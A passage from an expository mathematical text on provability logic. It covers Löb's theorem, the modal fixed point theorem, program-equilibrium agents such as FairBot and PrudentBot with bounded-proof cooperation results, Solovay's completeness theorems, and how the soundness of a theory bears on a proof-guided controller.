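Gödel's sentence is therefore equivalent to the consistency of T. Henkin's sentence is equivalent to a trivial truth, which again gives Löb's answer to Henkin, that the sentence is provable. A sentence equivalent to its own refutability is equivalent to the inconsistency of T. When T is PA, this sentence is false, but PA can't refute it.

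The equation p ↔ □(p → q) contains a second letter, so the rank alone no longer determines the values. Its solution is □q. To check this, we substitute □q for p and get □q ↔ □(□q → q). The right-to-left direction is Löb's axiom. The other direction holds because q → (□q → q) is a tautology, so Necessitation and Distribution give □q → □(□q → q).

This answer follows from a general rule. If A(p) is a single boxed formula □C(p), replacing every p inside the box with ⊤ gives the solution □C(⊤). Here C(p) is p → q, and ⊤ → q is equivalent to q, so the solution is □q. The rule also gives ⊤ and □⊥ for the second and third equations in the table. It works because □C(⊤) and □C(□C(⊤)) have the same value at every world. If □C(⊤) is true at a world, it is also true at every world that world points to, so putting □C(⊤) for p inside the box has the same effect as putting ⊤ for p, and □C(□C(⊤)) is true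 as well. If □C(⊤) is false at a world, following the arrows leads to a last world where C(⊤) is false. □C(⊤) is true at that last world and at every world beyond it, so C(□C(⊤)) is also false at that last world, which makes □C(□C(⊤)) false at the original world.

The fourth equation also clarifies the proof of Löb's theorem. That proof uses a self-referential sentence B with B ↔ (□B → A). By Necessitation and Distribution, □B is equivalent to □(□B → A), which is the equation p ↔ □(p → q) with □B for p and A for q. So □B is equivalent to □A, and B is therefore equivalent to □A → A, the theorem's hypothesis.

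### What happens to self-reference

If an equation defines a sentence in terms of itself, and every self-mention is under a box, then T proves the sentence equivalent to one without self-reference, as long as □ means ordinary provability in T. For example, T proves that G is equivalent to Con(T), which doesn't mention itself. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) carry the uniqueness result over to arithmetic. If two sentences satisfy the same equation of this kind in PA, then PA proves them equivalent, however they were constructed. They use this to calculate how programs that read each other's source code will act.

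The theorem also covers several sentences that refer to one another. Suppose p means "q is provable" and q means "p is not provable", so p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p. Substituting the second equivalence into the first gives p ↔ □¬□p, and replacing the inner p with ⊤ gives □¬□⊤, which is equivalent to □⊥. So p means that T is inconsistent, and q becomes ¬□□⊥, "T does not prove that it is inconsistent", with neither solution containing p or q.

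The diagonal lemma is still necessary, because logicians use it to prove that PA satisfies Löb's axiom. The theorem also doesn't cover self-reference that involves the size of a proof, because GL's box can't express a limit on proof size. Saitou and Noguchi construct a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "this sentence has no proof whose code is below N", where N is a number they can make as large as they like. The sentence is true, because a proof with a code below N would make it false, and PA is sound, so it proves no false sentences. PA can prove the sentence by checking the finitely many codes below N, but every proof has a code of at least N, so for a large enough N, nobody could write one out.

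### Deciding what GL proves

GL is decidable, meaning a program can determine for every formula whether GL proves it. A formula of length n that isn't a theorem fails in some diagram with at most 2ⁿ worlds, so in principle the program can try all such diagrams. A better method searches trees of limited depth, one branch at a time, and its memory use grows only polynomially with the length of the formula.

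This places the problem in the complexity class PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Many complexity theorists believe that such problems have no polynomial-time solution, though nobody has proved it. *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic* (Pakhomov, 2013) reports that the problem for GL is PSPACE-complete even for formulas with only one letter. For formulas without letters there is a polynomial-time method, because the table of ranks needs only one row for each part of the formula and one more column than the number of boxes.

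Several proof assistants can now carry out this kind of reasoning. Maggesi and Perini Brogi added a procedure to HOL Light that searches for a proof while keeping track of worlds and arrows. If the search succeeds, it returns a checked theorem that GL proves the formula, and otherwise it returns the information needed to construct a countermodel. HOLMS, a HOL Light library for several modal logics described in *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025), includes a similar prover and countermodel builder. Saitou and Noguchi's Lean formalisation includes a proof that a formula is derivable in GL exactly when it is true at the root of every finite tree. It also covers the link to arithmetic, including Solovay's theorem, which to their knowledge nobody had formalised in a proof assistant before.

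## Programs that act on proofs about each other

The program P acts once it finds a proof of a claim about its equipment. A program can also act on proofs about another program, which may itself be searching for proofs about the first. Each program's action then depends on what a theory proves about the other's, so their definitions are circular, like the equations in the fixed point theorem. Provability logic correctly predicts what such programs do if they have unlimited time and the theory is sound. For programs with limited time, the predictions need a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof lengths, and some of those cases are still open.

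### A Prisoner's Dilemma with readable source code

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose once, without seeing each other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). With Critch's payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other player does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

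In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. CliqueBot, for example, cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and two copies of it form an equilibrium in which both cooperate. This cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect.

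FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues presented in 2014, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. It responds to the opponent's behaviour rather than to how the opponent's code is written. This idealised FairBot can search through PA's proofs forever, and it counts as defecting if no such proof exists.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let p be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let q be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". PA can represent the code of both programs, so it proves p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. These equivalences seem to leave each program unable to cooperate until the other does.

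Suppose PA proves p ∧ q. Then it proves both p and q, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q). By Löb's theorem, PA proves p ∧ q. Each FairBot therefore eventually finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates too. The argument uses only the two equivalences, so the programs could be written in different programming languages.

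Löb's theorem was an obstacle for P because T proves "if Safe(*a*) is provable, then *a* is safe" only when it already proves Safe(*a*). The corresponding conditional for the FairBots is true by design, because a proof that they cooperate makes them cooperate, whereas a proof that a controller is safe doesn't make it safe. PA can verify the FairBots' conditional from their code before anyone knows whether a proof of cooperation exists.

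The rank-by-rank method gives the same answer. Every boxed formula is true at rank 0, so p and q are both true there. At each higher rank, they are true because they are true at all lower ranks. Both equations therefore have the solution ⊤, and PA proves p and q.

Other matches have solutions whose truth value changes with rank, such as □⊥. The actual outcome is the value on which the row settles, because these solutions are built from □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. Each of those sentences is false, since PA is sound, and each is also false in the diagram at high enough ranks.

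The simplest example is FairBot against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The sentence "DefectBot cooperates" is equivalent to ⊥, so FairBot cooperates if and only if □⊥ is true. PA is consistent, so FairBot defects. But PA can't prove that FairBot defects, because that would amount to proving Con(PA). Against CooperateBot, which always cooperates, FairBot finds a short proof of this and cooperates.

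Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium, assuming that FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, and a player who switches to another program cannot get 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

### PrudentBot and the stronger theory

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, where a defector would get 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point without losing FairBot's cooperation. PrudentBot cooperates if and only if two conditions hold:

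- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom Con(PA), proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The second condition is meant to identify opponents that punish defection. FairBot is one of them, but PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can, because the statement is equivalent to Con(PA), which is an axiom of PA+1.

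PA+1 proves a sentence A exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → A, so the second condition can also be written in the modal language. Against FairBot it becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is always true. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates with it, which is the same condition that FairBot uses. The Löb argument applies again, so both cooperate.

If PrudentBot ran the second check in PA instead, it would be □¬□⊥, which is true only at rank 0. PrudentBot would then defect against FairBot. FairBot would find no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it would also defect.

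PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. The first condition for cooperation holds, but the second requires PA+1 to prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. In modal terms, PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if □□⊥ is true, that is, if and only if PA proves its own inconsistency.

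The table gives the action at each rank. The last column gives the actual action.

| Program and opponent | Condition for cooperating | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | ⊤ | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D | D |
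| PrudentBot with both checks in PA, against FairBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot against that version of PrudentBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D | D |

PrudentBot also cooperates with a copy of itself. It defects against DefectBot for the same reason FairBot does, and PA+1 can prove that it defects, so PrudentBot also meets the second condition.

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal formula determines whether such a program cooperates, and every claim in the formula about another program's action appears under a box. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it compares source code. When two modal agents meet, their formulas give equations that can be solved with the fixed point theorem, so we can work out the outcome without searching for proofs in PA.

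### What the guarantee against exploitation assumes

FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates. They avoid exploitation because what PA proves about the opponent is true. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explicitly bases the guarantee for FairBot on the assumption that PA proves only true facts about the outputs of the programs involved.

PA can't prove this assumption, even in the simplest case. The sentence "if FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, then DefectBot cooperates" is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is Con(PA). People establish the guarantee by reasoning about PA from outside it.

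The guarantee needs a stronger soundness assumption against some opponents than others. If the opponent halts, the consistency of PA is enough, because each step of the opponent's run can be verified in PA, so PA can prove what the opponent does.

If an opponent may run forever, FairBot can cooperate with it and get no cooperation back, even when FairBot's theory is consistent. For example, FairBot could use PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" against an opponent that searches for a PA proof of 0 = 1 and cooperates once it finds one. FairBot's theory proves that this search succeeds, so FairBot cooperates, but the opponent searches forever. This cannot happen if the theory is Σ1-sound, since "the opponent eventually outputs C" is a Σ1 sentence.

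### Limited proof length

The original FairBot would search forever against DefectBot, so it can't play a real game. Critch therefore studied FairBotₖ, which searches only for proofs of at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. He writes □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most k symbols".

When the search is limited, two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate once k is large enough. The limit makes the circle look even more like a deadlock, because it seems that each copy should wait for the other until the limit is reached and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

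This follows from his bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. The theorem then states:

If T proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) holds for all k, then there is a number k̂ such that T proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

To apply the theorem, let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ" and f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. T can prove this implication from the code for all k at once, so the theorem applies.

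The theorem covers theories that can represent every computable function, write a number k with roughly log k symbols, and use abbreviations in proofs. How fast f must grow depends on how many symbols T needs to verify a proof. Suppose that whenever A has a proof of n symbols, T can prove this fact with at most E(n) symbols. Then f must outgrow E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E to be roughly linear for practical proof systems, in which case any f that grows faster than log k is enough.

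The logarithm comes from the length of numerals. T can prove a statement about all k with a proof of some fixed length. Proving the instance for a particular k then takes only a few more lines containing the numeral for k. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, the search may use 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, but k has only 333 binary digits. A proof about programs with large budgets can therefore be much shorter than those budgets.

The proof of the theorem follows the twelve lines of Löb's argument while counting symbols. It uses a diagonal formula B(k) that T proves equivalent to □_g(k) B(k) → p(k), where g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). If B(k) has a proof within g(k) symbols, T can combine it with a check of that proof to get a proof of p(k). For large k, this proof of p(k) fits within f(k) symbols, so the theorem's hypothesis gives p(k). T therefore proves B(k) for all large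 k with a single proof of fixed length. The instance for a given k needs only about log k more symbols, so for large k, B(k) has a proof within g(k) symbols, and p(k) follows.

Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs. He calls a program G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever some proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols shows that the opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once the parameter k of each is large enough. If E is linear, a multiple of ℓ² grows fast enough. The two programs don't need similar code or the same k.

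### The growth condition and the missing threshold

The journal version, Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), presents the theorem as applicable to formal verification software and theorem provers. According to Levine, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol later found a gap in the published proof and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July 2026.

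One of Levine's open problems is to show that a specific proof system meets the theorem's requirement of "internal domination", and then to use the repaired cooperation argument to calculate a threshold for FairBotₖ. "Internal domination" most likely means that T itself must prove that f outgrows the other quantities in the argument. The 2016 version requires only that this be true, and a contrived choice of f shows that this condition is too weak.

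Let p(k) be the statement that no number below k codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, and let f(k) = k if p(k) is true and f(k) = 0 otherwise. If T is consistent, then f(k) = k for every k, so f grows fast enough, but T can't prove this. T proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, because either p(k) is true or f(k) is 0, and no proof has zero symbols. The 2016 theorem would then imply that T proves p(k) for all large k. This amounts to Con(T), which a consistent T can't prove.

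This f no longer qualifies if T has to prove that it grows fast enough. FairBotₖ only needs f(k) = k, and T can easily prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k. The objection therefore doesn't affect the cooperation result, although the proof only shows that a threshold k̂ for k exists, without calculating it.

Levine asks a more general question about proof length in Löb's theorem. Given a proof of □A → A with k symbols, how many symbols can the shortest proof of A require, as a function of k and the length of A? At several points in the twelve-line proof, T has to prove that an earlier proof exists, and the number of symbols this takes depends on the system. Levine writes that a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first step, he suggests running bounded searches in a weak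 system for two specific programs and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. He also asks whether this value grows polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions.

### A concrete system, checked in Lean

Critch's argument covers any proof system that meets his conditions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyzed one specific system, S. S is PA with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

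The researchers formalised S and the games in the proof assistant Lean, building on Saitou and Noguchi's library. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, and language models wrote most of the code over about two months. Lean's kernel checks every proof, so trusting the proofs doesn't depend on who wrote them. A reader still has to judge whether the definitions correctly express the intended concepts. Besides the library's definitions, the results depend on ten others, which specify, for example, the length of a proof, the meaning of □ₖ and what it means for a program to take an action.

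About 96,000 of the lines prove a bounded form of Internal necessitation. If a sentence has a proof of n symbols, S can prove that it does, using a number of symbols bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in n. This is much weaker than the linear bound Critch expected, but it is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is at most a power of log k, and the result is still far below k for large k. Duclaux and colleagues state the bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k, which avoids the problem with contrived growth functions.

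They also found an error in 2022 work by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, which gave the example that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. For large k, it defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot. If there were a proof of the conditional, DIMCID would defect, and the conditional would be true because its antecedent would be false. By the bounded Löb theorem, such a proof therefore exists for large k. The 2022 example looks right because CooperateBot never defects, which shows how misleading these definitions can be.

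### DupocBot against CupodBot

The 2022 paper used the name DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", for what is essentially FairBotₖ. CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. The outcome of a match between DupocBot and CupodBot was an open problem.

Without a limit on proof length, the outcome follows quickly from the ranks. Let d be "DupocBot cooperates" and c be "CupodBot cooperates". The equations are d ↔ □c and c ↔ ¬□¬d, and their solutions are □⊥ for d and ¬□⊥ for c. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, written (D, C).

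This calculation doesn't carry over directly to limited searches. The rank method relies on the fact that a consistent theory can't prove any sentence unprovable, but such a theory can prove that a sentence has no proof of at most k symbols. Each program's action then depends on whether a proof of this kind of statement fits within its own limit.

Duclaux and colleagues get around the problem by using the symmetry of S. Swapping the two action constants throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, because no axiom distinguishes between them. Suppose DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. After the swap, this becomes a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot. CupodBot finds that proof and defects, so the original proof had a false conclusion, which is impossible because S is sound. DupocBot therefore finds no proof and defects. CupodBot cooperates because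 it finds no proof either, since swapping the constants back would give DupocBot one.

The outcome is (D, C) for every k, so "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot" is always true, although its shortest proof is longer than k symbols.

The result depends on S being exactly symmetric between the action constants C and D. S includes the axiom about the actions in both orders, so swapping the constants never makes a proof longer. A sentence about a program must also contain a name for that program, and an ordinary numeral for its code would not change under the swap. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build the names from the action constants, so that the swap turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot. In a system that codes C as 0 and D as 1, the result would need a different proof, if it holds there at all.

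### Searches that fail

The formalisation covers 78 pairings of twelve programs and determines the outcome in 69 of them. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how long S takes to prove that a search has failed.

One of the unresolved matches is between DupocBot and CupodTrollBot. CupodTrollBot searches all proofs of at most k symbols for one that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot's. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot has different code, so the search fails and CupodTrollBot cooperates at every k. To cooperate in return, DupocBot has to find a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates. This proof must show, also in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search finds nothing.

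Such a proof can't always fit within k symbols. Suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate and S would have proved a falsehood. The search therefore fails and the program defects. It is then true that the program defects against itself, but S has no proof of this of at most k symbols.

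In the match with CupodTrollBot, the length of the proof is related to the consistency of S. If S had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of any statement, and CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. A proof that the search fails therefore also shows that S has no proof of a contradiction of roughly that length.

Let Con_S(n) be the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S can prove Con_S(n) for any particular n by checking every possible proof, but the number of steps grows exponentially with n, so the question is how much shorter a proof can be.

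Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in a 1986 paper, showed that for some constant ε > 0, every proof of Con_S(n) has at least n^ε symbols. Pudlák also showed that theories like PA have polynomial-length proofs of these statements, which are far shorter than the exhaustive check. DupocBot can find its proof about CupodTrollBot only if S has a proof of Con_S(n) with only about n symbols. Whether such a proof exists is an open question, as far as Duclaux and colleagues know. The outcome is (C, C) if DupocBot finds its proof and (D, C) if it doesn't.

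The same question affects PrudentBot. A version that runs both of its checks with limit k still defects against CooperateBot when k is large. Against DupocBot, however, it has to prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which again means proving that a search of length k fails. The original PrudentBot uses PA+1 for this check, but Duclaux and colleagues note that the only substitute in the bounded setting is a larger limit. If both checks have the same limit, it is unknown whether PrudentBot and DupocBot cooperate, although without limits they provably do.

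Other programs avoid proofs by running the opponent's code and responding to the result. Two such programs would simulate each other forever if nothing stopped them, so each has a small probability of acting without simulating. According to Levine, supporters of this approach consider it more robust than relying on Löb's theorem.

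## Derivability compared with truth

FairBot avoids exploitation because PA is sound, but PA can't prove its own soundness. Explaining how a fact about PA can be unprovable in PA requires distinguishing three things that are easy to confuse: worlds in a diagram, models of PA, and the standard model.

A world is just a point in a diagram, whereas a model of PA is a whole number system in which PA's axioms hold and every arithmetical sentence is either true or false. The standard model is one of these systems, and non-standard models add infinite elements to it. The condition for □A to be true differs from case to case:

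| Where we evaluate □A | □A is true there when |
|---|---|
| A world in a GL diagram | A is true at every world its arrows lead to |
| A model of PA | some element, possibly an infinite one, satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of A" |
| The standard model | PA proves A |

Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 states that T proves A exactly when A is true in every model of T. T cannot use this to establish its own soundness by arguing that any provable A is true in every model of T, and therefore in whichever model T describes. The argument fails because □A can be true in a non-standard model even though A has no proof.

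### Proofs that only a non-standard model contains

The theory PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, so by the completeness theorem it has a model M. Some element c of M satisfies the formula "c codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA". This element can't be an ordinary number, because for each ordinary number n, PA proves by calculation that n doesn't code such a proof, and everything PA proves is true in M. So c is infinite. It satisfies the arithmetical definition of a proof, but it codes an infinitely long object that nobody could write out or give to a checker.

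In M, □⊥ is true and ⊥ is false, so □⊥ → ⊥ is false. PA proves only what is true in all its models, so it doesn't prove □⊥ → ⊥.

The same happens with every sentence A that T doesn't prove. By Löb's theorem, T doesn't prove □A → A either, so □A is true and A is false in some model of T. If Safe(*a*) is true but unprovable, some model of T contains a "proof" of Safe(*a*), yet the controller in that model enters state X after an infinite number of steps. This doesn't endanger the real equipment, but T's axioms don't exclude it.

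The usual argument for PA's soundness uses induction on the lines of a proof. M satisfies all of PA's induction axioms, but this argument needs a formula that means "line n is true", and by Tarski's theorem PA's language has no such formula covering all sentences.

Henk's *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL* shows that models of PA can form a diagram. Henk draws an arrow from M to N when N can be constructed inside M together with a formula that defines truth in N. Then □A is true in M exactly when A is true in every model M points to. In some models, "Gödel's sentence G is provable" is true and G is false. Such a model can't point to itself, because □G would then make G true there. A model in which PA is inconsistent points to no model, like a world of rank 0.

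### Solovay's first theorem

Solovay proved in 1976 that GL completely describes provability in PA. GL proves a modal formula if and only if PA proves every arithmetical sentence we can get by replacing the formula's letters with sentences. Showing that PA proves all such sentences for each theorem of GL only requires checking GL's axioms and rules. For the converse, Solovay had to take any formula that GL doesn't prove and find replacements for its letters that produce a sentence PA doesn't prove.

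Japaridze and de Jongh (1998), in *The Logic of Provability*, give the proof in full. It copies a finite diagram into arithmetic:

1. Take a finite diagram in which A is false at world 1, and world 1 points to all the others. Add a world 0 that points to every world in the diagram.
2. Define a function h that starts at world 0 and goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If a number codes a proof in PA that h does not end up at world w, and h is at a world that points to w, then h moves to w. Otherwise it stays where it is.
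3. Let S_w be the sentence "h ends up at w". The definition of h mentions these sentences, and they mention h, so the construction needs a version of the diagonal lemma.
4. Replace each letter p by the disjunction of the sentences S_w for those worlds w of the original diagram where p is true.

The function h moves to a world only after a proof is found that h won't stay there. Since h follows arrows in a finite diagram without loops, it can move only finitely many times, and PA proves that it ends up at exactly one world.

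What PA can prove about the sentences S_w then depends on the arrows between worlds. Suppose h ends up at w and w points to u. PA can't prove that h doesn't end up at u, because every provable sentence has arbitrarily long proofs, and h would have moved to u when it reached a later proof of that sentence. If w isn't world 0, PA also proves that h ends up at one of the worlds w points to, since it has a proof that h doesn't stay at w. PA can carry out both arguments. An induction on the length of formulas then shows that S_w provably implies the arithmetical translation of every formula true at w and the negation of the translation of every formula false at w. In particular, S_1 provably implies the negation of A's translation.

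The function h never leaves world 0. If it ended up at some other world w, PA would prove that h moves on from w. That Σ1 sentence would be false, which is impossible because PA is Σ1-sound. So PA has no proof of ¬S_1, since such a proof would move h from 0 to 1. If PA proved the translation of A, it would also prove ¬S_1, so it doesn't prove the translation.

The formula □p → p, for example, fails in a diagram with a single world where p is false. The function h moves to world 1 if and only if PA proves that it doesn't end up there, so S_1 is equivalent to □¬S_1. By the fixed point theorem, S_1 is equivalent to □⊥. Since p is true nowhere, step 4 replaces it with a contradiction, and □p → p becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is Con(PA). The simplest case of Solovay's construction therefore gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Applying the construction to □p ∨ □¬p gives a sentence that PA neither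 proves nor refutes.

### The principles that are always true

Con(PA) is unprovable in PA, but it is true. So are all the other instances of □A → A. Solovay's second theorem concerns modal formulas that are true in the standard model whichever sentences replace the letters. They are exactly the theorems of GLS, which consists of GL's theorems and all formulas □A → A, with modus ponens as the only rule. (Japaridze and de Jongh call this logic S.)

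To prove the theorem, we again start with a formula A that the logic doesn't prove. Some diagram then makes A false at its bottom world and makes □B → B true there for every boxed part □B of A. This time we use the bottom world itself as world 0 instead of adding a new one. Because □B → B holds there, the translation works at world 0 too, so S_0 implies the negation of A's translation. Since S_0 is true, A's translation is false. For this reason, the lecture notes *The Logic of Provability* (not Japaridze and de Jongh's chapter of the same title) compare world 0 to the standard model.

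A program can decide whether GLS proves a formula A by checking whether GL proves that A follows from the assumptions □B → B, one for each subformula □B of A. For example, ¬□¬□⊥ means "T does not prove its own consistency". GL proves □¬□⊥ → □⊥, and with the assumption □⊥ → ⊥ this gives ¬□¬□⊥. So the formula is true for every sound theory T, but GL doesn't prove it, and PA doesn't prove it about itself.

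GLS has to give up Necessitation, the rule for boxing theorems. If it kept the rule, it would be inconsistent:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □⊥ → ⊥ | instance of □A → A |
| 2 | □(□⊥ → ⊥) | line 1, Necessitation |
| 3 | □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥ | Löb's axiom |
| 4 | □⊥ | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | ⊥ | lines 1 and 4 |

The mistake is in line 2, which falsely states that PA proves its own consistency. Line 1 states only that PA is consistent, which is true. The rule works in GL because every theorem of GL is provable in PA under every reading of the letters. GLS also contains truths about PA, such as its soundness, that people establish by means other than a proof in PA. Boxing one of these would falsely state that PA proves it.

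Japaridze and de Jongh define the provability logic of T relative to a metatheory U as the modal principles about T's proofs that U can verify. If T is sound, this logic is GL when U is T itself, and GLS when U consists of all true arithmetical sentences. A weaker U can also verify all of GLS. PA does so when T is IΣ1, a theory weaker than PA that allows induction only for Σ1 formulas. What P can conclude from a report that Safe(*a*) is provable therefore depends on the theory in which P reasons about the prover.

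### Unsound theories that obey the same logic

GL's laws hold for any extension of PA with mechanically recognisable axioms, including unsound extensions. For example, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" satisfies Necessitation, Distribution and Internal necessitation, and therefore Löb's theorem, but it also proves its added axiom, which is false.

This theory's unsoundness can be detected in the modal language. The theory proves that PA is inconsistent, so it also proves its own inconsistency, written □⊥, which GL doesn't prove. A theorem by Albert Visser implies that the theory's provability logic is GL plus □⊥. Any theory that proves □⊥ either is inconsistent or falsely proves that it is, so nobody should rely on it.

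An unsound theory can have the same provability logic as PA. One example is PA with the added axiom "some program runs forever although PA proves that it halts", which denies PA's Σ1-soundness. This axiom is false, so the theory is unsound, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that it is still Σ1-sound. Its provability logic is therefore GL, as it is for PA.

Solovay's construction also works for this theory, with h searching through its proofs instead of PA's. The construction uses soundness only to show that h never leaves world 0, and Σ1-soundness is enough for that. So for every formula that GL doesn't prove, some substitution of sentences for its letters gives a sentence that the enlarged theory doesn't prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result, due to de Jongh and others, that GL is the provability logic of every theory that proves no false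 Σ1 sentence and includes a certain amount of induction and exponentiation.

The false axiom can still lead P to perform an unsafe action. Imagine a machine that goes through PA's proofs in order. Whenever it reaches a proof that some program halts, it runs that program until it halts, switches on a motor for a moment, and continues with the next proof. Since PA is Σ1-sound, all these programs halt, so the motor keeps switching on forever. The unsound theory proves that the motor eventually stays off, because its axiom implies that one of the programs runs forever. If Safe(*a*) means "after *a*, the motor eventually stays off", and *a* starts this machine, then P would find a proof of Safe(*a*) in the unsound theory and perform *a*. Safe(*a*) is neither Π1 nor Σ1, since it has the form "there is a step after which, at every later step, the motor is off".

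The two unsound theories and PA compare as follows. In each row, □ means provability in the theory named there.

| Theory | Σ1-sound | Sound | Principles it always proves | Principles that are always true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | yes | yes | GL | GLS |
| PA plus "PA is not Σ1-sound" | yes | no | GL | GL plus ¬□⊥ and □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B) |
| PA plus "PA is inconsistent" | no | no | GL plus □⊥ | GL plus ¬□⊥ and □□⊥ |

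The last column comes from a 1989 theorem by Lev Beklemishev, who found all the logics that can occur there. The always-true principles are GLS if and only if the theory is sound, so this column separates sound theories from unsound ones. But finding out which logic belongs there means comparing the theory's theorems with the truth, which would already show whether the theory is sound.

According to Japaridze and de Jongh, the principles a theory always proves show only its "height", which is finite if one of the sentences □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on is true, and infinite otherwise. Every Σ1-sound theory has infinite height, but so do some theories that aren't Σ1-sound. A theory can therefore have exactly GL as its provability logic and still prove that some program halts when it doesn't. So observing that a prover reasons about its own proofs just as PA does is no evidence that its theorems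 are true.

### Gödel's reading of the box in 1933

The first modal logic of provability included the axiom □A → A. In a short 1933 paper, Gödel translated intuitionistic logic, in which a statement counts as true only if it has a proof, into a modal system now called S4, reading □ as "is provable". The other axioms of S4 include Distribution and □A → □□A, and it has the rule of Necessitation.

As Gödel pointed out, the box in S4 can't mean provability in a fixed theory that includes PA. S4 has □⊥ → ⊥ as an axiom and by Necessitation proves □(□⊥ → ⊥). *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) gives this derivation and notes that, if the box is read as formal provability, the conclusion would mean that the theory proves its own consistency. These two formulas are the first two lines of the table that showed why GLS can't have Necessitation. Because GLS gives up this rule, its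 box can still mean provability in a fixed theory.

Gödel's box has a natural reading as informal provability, which means proof by any correct mathematical means. A correct proof establishes its conclusion, so □A → A holds. The argument for this is itself informal mathematics, so it makes sense to box it too. There is no agreed definition of informal provability, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Timothy Williamson's proposal that a hypothesis is absolutely provable if it "can in principle be known by a normal mathematical process". As *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) observes, Gödel didn't define the concept either, but gave a theory of how it should behave. (A later logic of explicit proofs uses names for particular proofs to give S4 a precise arithmetical reading.)

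The argument that PA is sound is a proof in this informal sense. A designer who says that P "acts only on what is provable" may mean informal provability, in which case P trivially acts only on truths. But P searches for proofs in one fixed theory, so the designer has to argue separately that the theory is sound.

### Which formula means "provable"

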